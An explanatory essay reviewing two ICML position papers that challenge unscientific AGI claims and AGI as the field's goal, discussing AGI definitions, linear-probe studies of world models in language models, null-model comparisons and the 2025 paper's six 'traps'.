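# Two ICML Position Papers Against AGI Claims and AGI as a Research Goal

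## What AGI means, and the 2023 study that set off the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. In 2024 and 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest research conferences, published two papers that object to how AI researchers use the idea. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), by Altmeyer, Demetriou and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology, argues that meaningful patterns inside a model are not evidence of general intelligence. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, argues that AGI should not be the field's single goal. A reader can accept either objection without the other, because whether there is good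 evidence that AGI is close is a separate question from whether the whole field should pursue it.

Both are position papers, which are peer-reviewed but argue for a view about the field instead of reporting a new method or result. ICML introduced a separate track for them in 2024. The programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, in *ICML 2024*, explained that many of the most important discussions in machine learning were taking place outside technical papers. Reviewers judge whether a submission states a clear position, supports it with reasoning and evidence, and is likely to start a useful discussion. They need not agree with it (Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*). For 2025, ICML also required the title to state the position and the main text to answer at least one serious opposing view. The 2026 rules also ask for positions that are "non-obvious, falsifiable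 and defendable". Acceptance therefore means that reviewers thought the case worth hearing, but it does not commit ICML to the conclusion. The same 2024 proceedings contain a position paper in favour of measuring progress towards AGI.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter gives the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is work that people pay for or would pay for. The definition doesn't specify which humans count, how much work is "most", or whether a system must do the work or only be able to do it. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), where he kept the term AGI but did not define it.

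Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the pro-measurement paper in the 2024 proceedings, rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks on which it reaches that standard, including learning something new. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, with "Superhuman" above that. To be rated at a given level as a general system, an AI must reach that level on most cognitive tasks.

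In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI". They judged that no public system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level they thought closest to most older ideas of what AGI means, and they placed OpenAI's threshold two levels higher, at "Virtuoso". They criticized that threshold because some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and because a system might be capable of valuable work that law or custom prevents it from doing.

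In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill does not measure intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because the person had to learn the game, but we can't infer it from a chess program's skill. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks lie from that experience. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks descended from this work, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Chollet wanted a precise definition to serve as a "North Star" for research, a role that Blili-Hamelin and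 co-authors later said AGI should not have.

The verdict on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depends on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning efficiency, the model either falls well short of people or practically matches them. The test, the newest of the ARC benchmarks, puts an AI into simple grid games whose rules and goals it has to work out for itself. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the score compares the number of actions the AI needs on each level with the number needed by people who are also new to the game, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a different setup it scored 99.9%.

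It is unclear whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. Learning unfamiliar games is not economically valuable work, and EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. A game score also cannot place Astra on the DeepMind ladder, which requires comparisons with skilled adults across most kinds of cognitive task.

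*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) made the comparison more systematically, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but failed under DeepMind's levels and under Chollet's definition based on skill acquisition. Under OpenAI's economic definition, the evidence was inconclusive. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another rater might score some of them differently. Still, the definitions measure different things, and more data about a system will not by itself make them agree.

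### From "sparks" to a map

The dispute over definitions became public in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on early experiments with OpenAI's model GPT-4. The word "sparks" caught on, and Altmeyer and colleagues use it critically, writing of "sparks" that are spurious. People largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done, as Aguilera Briones points out, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

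Bubeck and colleagues had studied what a system could do, but later that year two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied a model's internal workings. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) reported that they could read a map of the world out of a language model's internal numbers. None of the three definitions above makes such a finding a criterion for AGI, so getting from an internal map to general intelligence requires further argument. Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude such findings because they think a definition should concern capabilities, not the processes behind them, although they allow in a footnote that research into models' inner workings may one day supply useful measures.

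### How a linear probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The numbers the layers compute are called activations. In the models Gurnee and Tegmark studied, each list has between 4,096 and 8,192 unlabeled entries.

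A linear probe is a simple regression fitted to predict some outside fact from the activations. To probe for a place's location, the researchers run each place name through the model, without changing the model, and record the activations at the name's last token in one chosen layer. They stack these activations into a table Z, with one row for each of n places and one column for each of d activations. They put the true latitudes and longitudes into a second table Y, with n rows and two columns. They then look for a table of weights W, with d rows and two columns, such that Z multiplied by W is close to Y.

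Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which chooses the W that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights:

‖Y − ZW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The solution is

W = (Z'Z + λI)⁻¹ Z'Y

Here Z' is Z with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix (d rows and d columns, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the exponent −1 means matrix inverse. λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares, which has thousands of weights to adjust and can easily fit chance patterns in the training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation, trying different values and keeping the one that best predicted training examples left out of the fit.

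The researchers test W on names that were not used to find it. They multiply the activations for those names by W and compare the predicted coordinates with the true ones. They summarise the result as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

A high R² on new names means that a weighted sum can extract information about location from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves note that this does not mean the model uses that information. The calculation also uses the true coordinates, Y, so some of the geography in the resulting map may come from the probe.

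### What Gurnee and Tegmark found

They probed three of Meta's Llama-2 language models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They built six collections of names, three for space and three for time. The table gives the R² of linear probes on held-out names for the smallest and largest models.

| Names | Number | The probe predicts | R², 7 billion | R², 70 billion |
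|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

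Predictions were consistently better for larger models, and they improved over roughly the first half of the layers before levelling off. More flexible, nonlinear probes helped only a little, raising R² from 0.911 to 0.926 for places worldwide in the largest model. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions noticeably worse.

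Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the map came from the probe rather than the model. A model might store only which country each place belongs to. A probe could then learn coordinates for each country and put every town at its country's centre, which would roughly resemble a real map. They removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and used the probe to predict where its places were. They measured error as the share of predictions that landed closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place did, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, removing countries raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself encodes relative location, and conceded that a hierarchy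 of yes-or-no features, with regions larger or smaller than countries, could produce the same result. For New York, the error with a whole borough removed was 0.433, close to chance.

Finding this information in the model doesn't show that the model uses it. In the first version of the paper, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons (individual computing units) whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some whose activity tracked location or date, and called this "very strong evidence" that the model uses such features. They overstated the evidence, since a neuron can track a quantity without affecting the output much.

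The revised version includes a better test, in which Gurnee and Tegmark set one "time neuron" in the smallest model to different fixed values and watched the model's predicted decade for a famous song, film and book. The top prediction changed all three times. They also switched off single neurons and looked for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one "space neuron", these included a sentence about Mount Etna that should have ended in "Europe". So at least a few neurons that carry information about time or place do affect what the model writes. But three titles and a handful of neurons are a small sample, and the results do not show that the model works anything out from a map.

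### Claims, reactions and Marcus's objection

In their first version, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models", meaning coherent models of the process that generated the training data. In the revision they claimed only that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model". But it was the first version that spread on X, where it had 1.6 million views by the time the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied a few days later. Altmeyer and colleagues recall that people there mostly reacted with excitement and surprise, and that many took it to show that language models were more than "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper for systems that recombine patterns in text without understanding them.

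In *Muddles about Models* (2023), Marcus accepted the results but rejected the interpretation. He wrote that correlations are not "causal, semantic models". People mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, so any method that tracks which words occur together will pick up some geography, and researchers had extracted it with much simpler techniques in 2009 and 2017. Gurnee and Tegmark cited earlier work of this kind and presented theirs as a confirmation with far larger models and more data. Marcus also pointed out that the published map placed dozens of cities in the Atlantic, and relayed the computer scientist Ernest Davis's remark that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees rather than a circle.

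These last two complaints may apply to the probe more than to the model, because the probe supplies the conversion to absolute coordinates and the researchers chose the straight-line scale. Davis raised a stronger objection and proposed an experiment to test it. Researchers would ask the model for the distance between a city that the map puts in the ocean and a city that it puts in the right place. If the model relies on the map, its answer should contain the same error. Davis offered "very long odds" that it would not. The first version of the study gives him some support, since Gurnee and Tegmark mention that their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial and temporal relations unless they reasoned in several steps.

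The dispute is partly about what the word "model" means. Marcus and Davis hold that a world model must support reliable inferences about new questions, and that a readable pattern is not enough. In 2025, Quanta Magazine wrote that researchers look for a whole world model inside a language model and find fragments, some of which may contradict each other, a description that fits neither side perfectly.

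Gurnee and Tegmark do not mention Marcus in the revision, but its softer conclusion and its experiments on single neurons partly address his criticism. The revision does not include Davis's distance test.

Gurnee and Tegmark do not discuss AGI either. The term appears only in their reference list, in the title of the "Sparks" paper, which they cite for the impressive abilities of language models. Their claim, which was bold at first, was about world models, and they did not extend it to general intelligence. Altmeyer and colleagues nevertheless chose this study as their main example in challenging the use of findings about models' inner workings "to support AGI claims".

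## The 2024 paper: why patterns inside a model do not show general intelligence

Patrick Altmeyer, Andrew Demetriou, Antony Bartlett and Cynthia Liem worked in Delft's Multimedia Computing group. Their paper grew out of Altmeyer's blog post *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, which was about Gurnee and Tegmark's map. Altmeyer had worked at the Bank of England, and most of the paper's examples come from economics. He found Gurnee and Tegmark's results interesting and did not object to linear probes, but he objected to "people with clout" overstating the results. He quoted Tegmark's comment on social media that language models "aren't mere stochastic parrots".

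Altmeyer and three colleagues posted a first version in February 2024 under the title *Against Spurious Sparks—Dovelating Inflated AI Claims*. They strengthened both the title and the claim in the version ICML published. In the first abstract, they wrote that finding readable patterns inside a model "should not be a surprising outcome". In the published abstract, they wrote that such patterns "cannot be seen as evidence in favor of AGI". Their experiments support the first claim well, but it is harder to settle whether the experiments support the second.

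### A map from an untrained network

The authors began by recovering a world map from a neural network that nobody had trained. From Gurnee and Tegmark's data they took 4,217 places in countries that were then in the top ten of the FIFA football rankings. Each place had ten features, among them a noisy version of its latitude and longitude:

noisy coordinate = 0.5 × true coordinate + 0.5 × noise

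They drew the noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 5. They then added 490 columns of random numbers to imitate the parts of a language model's training data that are unrelated to geography.

The network had random weights. It turned the 500 inputs for each place into 400 activations, each a weighted sum of the inputs squashed to lie between 0 and 1. The authors ran the inputs for every place through the network once, fitted a ridge regression to the activations of 3,374 places, and used it to predict the coordinates of the other 843. The predictions formed a rough map of the world. The authors acknowledge the fit is imperfect, and they show the map without giving an R².

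The method works because every activation carries a trace of the coordinates. With 400 different mixtures, the regression can find weights that amplify the trace and cancel much of the rest.

But this network received the answer as part of its input. If the spread of 5 is a standard deviation in degrees, doubling the noisy coordinate would typically put a place within a few degrees of its true position without any network. A language model receives only a name. The letters of "Dallas" don't give a location, so the model must have acquired any link with Texas in training. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that Llama-2's training data very probably contained coordinates, or facts closely related to them. That is plausible, but training would still have to extract those facts and attach them to the right names, and the experiment leaves this step out. The experiment is a fair warning that probes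 can recover whatever is in the input, but it provides little evidence about how a language model learns geography.

### Bond yields and economic growth

The next example uses principal component analysis rather than a neural network. This standard calculation replaces many related columns of numbers with a few weighted sums that keep most of the variation. The authors applied it to daily yields on US government bonds of different maturities. The first sum closely tracked the average level of yields, and the second tracked the gap between long-term and short-term yields, which economists watch as a sign of coming growth or recession. Although both are meaningful economic quantities, nobody credits principal component analysis with understanding the economy.

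They also trained a small network to predict US economic growth from bond yields, passing all the information through a layer of six neurons. A linear probe on those six activations recovered the level and the gap reasonably well, especially the gap. This is weaker evidence than the map, because they fitted and checked the probe on the same data from about 114 quarters.

### Hawks and doves

The last experiment comes closest to Gurnee and Tegmark's. Central bankers who favour high interest rates to control inflation are called hawks, and those who favour low rates are called doves. Shah and colleagues had further trained the language model RoBERTa to classify sentences from the US Federal Reserve as hawkish, dovish or neutral. Altmeyer and colleagues probed the resulting model, FOMC-RoBERTa, for consumer prices, producer prices and bond yields.

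The probes generally did better on later layers, as Gurnee and Tegmark's had, though the gains were small. The authors then compared the probes with autoregressive models, which forecast a quantity from its own recent values. The probes had lower average error for most indicators, but they were not significantly better or worse once the authors allowed for variation between test periods.

They also tested whether the inflation probe picked up anything specific to prices. They used ten sentences about rising prices, ten about falling prices, ten about rising numbers of hawks and ten about falling numbers of doves. For example, "Consumer prices are at all-time highs" was matched with "The number of hawks is at all-time highs". They reasoned that if the probe had tapped an understanding of the economy, its predictions for the bird sentences should be about the same as for random noise. Instead,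 the median prediction was above the noise level for hawks and below it for doves. It was also above the noise level for rising prices and below it for falling prices, by somewhat larger margins.

An appendix generalizes this into a "parrot test". A model fails if the probe reacts to irrelevant sentences as well as relevant ones. Passing would not prove understanding, but it would justify further investigation.

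The authors acknowledge that the experiment's ten sentences per group are too few to establish statistical significance. They wrote five sentences in each group themselves and picked the other five by hand from ChatGPT-generated candidates sorted by the probe's output. This probably favoured sentences with the expected effect, so the medians are a poor guide to how the probe responds to bird sentences in general. The authors mainly use the sentences to refute the claim that the probe reacts only to prices, and hand-picked examples can still do that. In July 2025 they released their code, the sentences and the activations as *Software and data underlying the publication*, so others can check their work.

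Another problem is that the probe was fitted only to central bank sentences, where almost everything that rises or falls is economic. A regression returns a number for any input, even a sentence on an unrelated subject. FOMC-RoBERTa might encode "something is rising" and "this is about prices" separately, and a probe fitted to such data could pick up only the first. The bird sentences are therefore evidence against using this probe to measure economic understanding, but they don't show that the model fails to distinguish prices from birds.

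### When a finding is evidence

The paper's general argument borrows from statistics the idea of a null hypothesis, the unexciting explanation that a test must be able to rule out before anyone accepts a stronger claim. Here the null hypothesis is that a model's outputs and activations merely reflect patterns in its training data. The alternative hypothesis is general intelligence, and whoever asserts it has the burden of proof. Random networks, bond yields and a small sentence classifier all contain meaningful patterns, so we should expect such patterns under the null hypothesis.

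Some invented numbers show how far this argument reaches. Suppose that before seeing any probe results, someone puts the chance that a model is generally intelligent at 10%. After a finding, Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

P(AGI | finding) = 0.1 × P(finding | AGI) ÷ [0.1 × P(finding | AGI) + 0.9 × P(finding | null)]

| Finding | Probability if the model is AGI | Probability under the null | Chance of AGI afterwards |
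|---|---|---|---|
| A map, equally likely either way | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% |
| A map, slightly less likely under the null | 0.95 | 0.76 | 12% |
| A result that is rare under the null | 0.60 | 0.03 | 69% |

The map is no evidence of AGI in the first row but weak evidence in the second, even though the null hypothesis also predicts it. Not finding a map would have been more informative in the second row, lowering the chance of AGI from 10% to about 2%.

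So a finding can be far from sufficient and still be some evidence. To justify "cannot be seen as evidence", Altmeyer and colleagues would have to show that a linear map is just as likely to appear in a system without general intelligence as in one with it. Their experiments show only that patterns are common in systems nobody considers intelligent. The comparison is also hard to make because, without an agreed definition of general intelligence, it is unclear how likely a generally intelligent system would be to contain such a map. In practice, the difference between 10% and 12% would hardly matter to anyone judging whether AGI is close.

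The same finding can be better evidence for a more modest hypothesis. A map found inside a model may be good evidence that the model represents geography, as Gurnee and Tegmark claimed, even if it is almost no evidence of general intelligence.

### Why people read too much into patterns

Altmeyer and colleagues draw on psychology to explain why researchers overlook the null hypothesis. People see patterns in random data, even when they are trained in statistics. They also explain unfamiliar things by analogy with themselves. When the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people moving geometric shapes in 1944, viewers read human stories into random movements. Later work links this anthropomorphism partly to loneliness and partly to a wish to feel competent with something hard to understand. Altmeyer and colleagues think this wish is strong among AI researchers, whose careers depend on showing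 mastery of opaque systems. Confirmation bias also contributes, because people ask how likely a result is if their favoured hypothesis is true but forget to ask how likely it is if the hypothesis is false.

This explains how researchers could go wrong, but it doesn't show that they did, because the authors did not measure how AI researchers interpret probes. Sceptics are prone to confirmation bias too. As an example of an inflated claim, the authors cite Google DeepMind's description of its geometry system AlphaGeometry as a milestone towards AGI. They object that logic programs could already prove the theorems of Euclidean geometry, but this carries less weight since AI's mathematical results of 2026.

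The 2024 paper recommends that researchers discuss their own biases when they interpret results, and draw no conclusions about AGI without strong hypothesis tests. It also calls for precise definitions of "intelligence" and "AGI", with independent review and outside audits of how people measure them. Finally, it proposes that science credit contributions as open-source software projects do, so that people earn recognition for finding faults in claims.

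### Comparisons with random models and word associations

Stronger tests need a better null model than a network that receives coordinates. One option is to replace a language model's trained weights with random ones and analyse it in the same way.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random models using sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe a model's activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature in words, then score how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, which supports the 2024 paper's warning about readable patterns. But features became less tied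 to particular words in deeper layers only in the trained models, so training had added something that the usual scores missed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It gives the comparison with random models a precise form:

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (number of random models + 1)

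With 100 random models, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. One example repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's test on Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters. This test avoids the main weakness of the Delft experiment because the model receives place names. A probe on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to tokens before further processing, reached an R² of about 0.45. After those embeddings passed through layers with random weights, R² was still about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the end of the network the difference was clearly larger than chance.

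This result gives both sides some support. A good part of the map doesn't depend on trained layers, as Altmeyer and colleagues would expect, but the trained layers do add to it. The embeddings were also trained, so a completely untrained model might do much worse. Pythia-160m is also far smaller than the models Gurnee and Tegmark studied.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word vectors as a different null model. Each vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near a given word. He ran Gurnee and Tegmark's test on these vectors instead of a language model's activations. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between places that share a name. The table compares them on 5,984 places that were not used to train the probes.

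| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors averaged over the name (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vector for the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Activations of Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Llama-2 is clearly the most accurate, but a method can get a high R² with very little knowledge of geography. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position of a place's true country would give an R² of about 0.96. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from assigning places to the right country, and even Llama-2 was poor at ordering places within a country. When he left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, every method did worse than guessing the average.

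Barenholtz's result is the best support so far for Marcus's original complaint, and it raises the probability of finding a map under the null hypothesis. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. The Wikipedia vectors had an advantage because each name was already matched to the right place, and he tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Whether models use what probes find

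A probe result can beat every null model even if the model being probed does not use the information. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations. An ordinary probe cannot show which description the model relies on, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained models further on small new tasks and examined how the models generalised.

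In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict simulated planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the equation that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different equations, none of them Newton's and none physically sensible. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law.

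The result supports Altmeyer and colleagues' argument because it shows that a model can make excellent predictions without learning the theory that would explain them. But the models tested were small and trained on a single kind of data, and a large language model might behave differently.

Other experiments support the opposing view. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used probes to find directions in a model's activations that corresponded to the positions of objects. They then changed the activations along those directions and asked the model where an object was. Its answers tended to shift to match the change, most cleanly for simple relations such as "left of".

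*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations for a real city away from the values that the city's true coordinates implied. The model became worse at naming the city's country. This suggests that the model uses the information, though a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than a shift to a predictable new answer. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on spatial information changed a model's outputs, but that the information was fragile and differed from one kind of spatial task to another.

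Even evidence that a model uses an internal pattern does not show that the model has general intelligence. In his blog post, Altmeyer varied the first principal component of bond yields while holding the others at zero, and the reconstructed yield curve moved up and down. Changing an internal number had a predictable, meaningful effect in a calculation that nobody would call intelligent.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) provide the most detailed evidence that models use these patterns, in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 language models short descriptions of relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" followed by "Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from another prompt, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. If the models stored "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, they should have named Daisy as her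 mother. Instead, they answered as though Eve had taken Beth's place in the family tree, as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother.

Similar results held for age comparisons, biological networks and other relationships, provided the model could do the reasoning. Large enough models could also do it with random three-letter strings instead of names, which is hard to explain by associations between familiar words. This is strong evidence that models build and use abstract structure. Qin and colleagues found that the models mostly stored separate links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system, as Gurnee and Tegmark's plots had suggested. However, the models read these relationships in a short prompt, and they may store the geography they learned in training differently.

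## The 2025 paper: six objections to AGI as the goal of AI research

Blili-Hamelin and co-authors object to AGI as a goal, rather than to weak evidence for it as Altmeyer and colleagues do. They argue that treating AGI as the goal makes it harder to decide what AI research should try to achieve, and they describe six obstacles to choosing good research goals, which they call "traps". They deliberately do not define AGI, because the disagreement over its meaning is part of their case.

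The paper began in spring 2023, when Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, proposed that a large group write a critique of AGI. Blili-Hamelin told Justin Hendrix about this in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025), a Tech Policy Press podcast. The paper has sixteen authors. More than half worked at universities in the United States, France and Germany, and most of the others worked at nonprofits or at companies such as Google and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One author, Katherine Heller of Google, was among the ICML programme chairs who introduced the position-paper track in 2024.

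Blili-Hamelin came to the subject through research on human intelligence. Working with Leif Hancox-Li, who later wrote much of the 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin noticed that critics of intelligence research and critics of AI evaluation had independently reached the same conclusions. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart then classified definitions of AGI and found that the definitions rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

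The co-authors differ in how strongly they object to AGI. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix it was a surprise to find many accounts of AGI "incredibly thoughtful". In the same interview Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said that people pursuing AGI abandon rigorous science because they believe they are working towards something inherently good. Eryk Salvaggio of the Rochester Institute of Technology called AGI a form of faith and advised policymakers to treat it as a political proposal. Their joint paper is milder than Mitchell's or Salvaggio's remarks, and it praises some work by supporters of AGI.

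### Vague goals and weak tests

The authors call the first trap the Illusion of Consensus. People who share a term assume that they share a goal, so they never discuss what the goal should be. One of the paper's examples is a 2023 VentureBeat article headed "AGI is coming faster than we think". Readers can accept or reject that forecast without noticing that they mean different things by AGI. "Contested ideas aren't a problem, unless people ignore these tensions," the authors wrote on their conference slides. Researchers also disagree about what privacy means, for example, and the disagreement helps the concept adapt to new technology.

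The paper claims that the "vast majority" of references to AGI fall into this trap, but it reports no count. The illusion looks fairly weak among researchers, since the paper cites many who complain that nobody knows what AGI is. It is probably stronger in politics. At the White House in January 2025, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son told President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon", and each listener could supply their own meaning for the term.

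Vague goals also lead to bad experiments, a trap the paper calls Supercharging Bad Science. Without a specified goal, researchers can't say which result would count as failure. They also have difficulty establishing external validity, meaning that a measurement corresponds to the real-world thing it is meant to capture. The paper cites a 2022 study by Fei and colleagues, presented in its title as a step towards AGI. They took a model's ability to link particular objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this ability matched what people mean by the word.

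The same trap includes confusing science with engineering. An engineer may only need to know whether a system works, while a scientist also wants to know whether it works for the reason proposed. Salvaggio compared this with the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's 1990s research on the builders of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI. Forsythe found that the question "Does it work?" guided them. A good benchmark score shows that a system works, but people often also treat it as support for a theory that the benchmark never tested.

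Researchers can also present exploratory work, which looks for patterns without a fixed hypothesis, as confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis chosen in advance. Someone who checks 20 unrelated patterns, each with a 5% chance of appearing by accident, has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Reporting only that pattern, as though it had been predicted, makes a chance result look like a confirmed prediction. A goal as vague as AGI makes this mislabelling easier, because researchers can describe almost any new ability afterwards as a step towards it.

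The 2025 paper relies on the 2024 paper for much of this, including its criticism of Gurnee and Tegmark. Their study is a poor example of harm done by AGI because its claim was about world models rather than AGI.

The word "general" causes trouble of its own. The authors call this trap Generality Debt, after "technical debt", the extra work that programmers store up for later when they take shortcuts. By calling a system general, developers can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The paper lists eight meanings of the word. A general system might be one that:

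- performs a wide variety of tasks
- can be trained for any task
- succeeds on tasks or data that were absent from its training
- handles different kinds of data, such as text and images
- performs in ways that surprise people

The remaining meanings concern the variety of a system's goals, the language people can use to state problems to it, and how it represents information internally. A system can be general in one of these senses and narrow in another. In Mitchell's example, developers combine newspapers, social media, fan fiction about the band NSYNC and pictures of cats as training data, and call the mixture general without examining it. They then have little basis for predicting how the system will behave.

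DeepMind's levels show that researchers can define generality more carefully. Putting off decisions also has advantages that the paper does not weigh. Users of a general-purpose model can find uses its developers never thought of, just as programmers sometimes take on technical debt for good reasons. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many problems it causes later, which the paper does not estimate.

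### Values, incentives and participation

Researchers fall into the trap of Presuming Value-Neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical although it depends on political, social or ethical judgements. "Intelligence", like "health", combines a description with a view of what is desirable. The authors' example is the idea of "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They do not work through it, but the formula shows what they mean:

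Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an AI system, μ is an environment it might act in, and V is the total reward the system can expect to collect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can simulate the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much. The weight does not depend on whether anyone cares about the task.

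Anyone who makes a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure the goal of research has decided which abilities are worth building. Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that they were measuring an ability, not recommending it, but that defends only the measure and not its use as a goal.

Incentives can lead researchers to adopt a goal before anyone has argued for it. The authors call this the Goal Lottery, building on Sara Hooker's account of a "hardware lottery", in which deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because the available chips suited it. They apply the idea to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. A company has an obvious reason to pursue work that people pay for, but that reason doesn't show that this is the best goal for science or society.

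The paper's other example is chasing benchmark records. A top score brings money and reputation, even if the test questions were in the model's training data or its developers tuned it to the test. The paper extends this criticism to ARC, Chollet's series of benchmarks. It acknowledges that ARC was an attempt to make AI research less uniform, but suggests that media attention may have turned it into another record to chase.

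The authors criticise AGI for being too vague to test, but they also criticise people for chasing the precise test that Chollet offers, which leaves supporters of AGI in a difficult position. Both complaints may be justified, but the second applies to any goal measured by a score, including the specific goals the authors would prefer.

The last trap is Normalized Exclusion, which means leaving out people who could help choose better goals. Some belong to communities that AI products affect. The paper's example is Google's photo app, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Others work in different disciplines. Developers who claim to be reproducing human intelligence, for example, often ignore what psychologists and cognitive scientists have learned about it. Mitchell described how the word "general" encourages this, because if a system can supposedly do medicine and mathematics,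 its developers see no need to learn from doctors or mathematicians.

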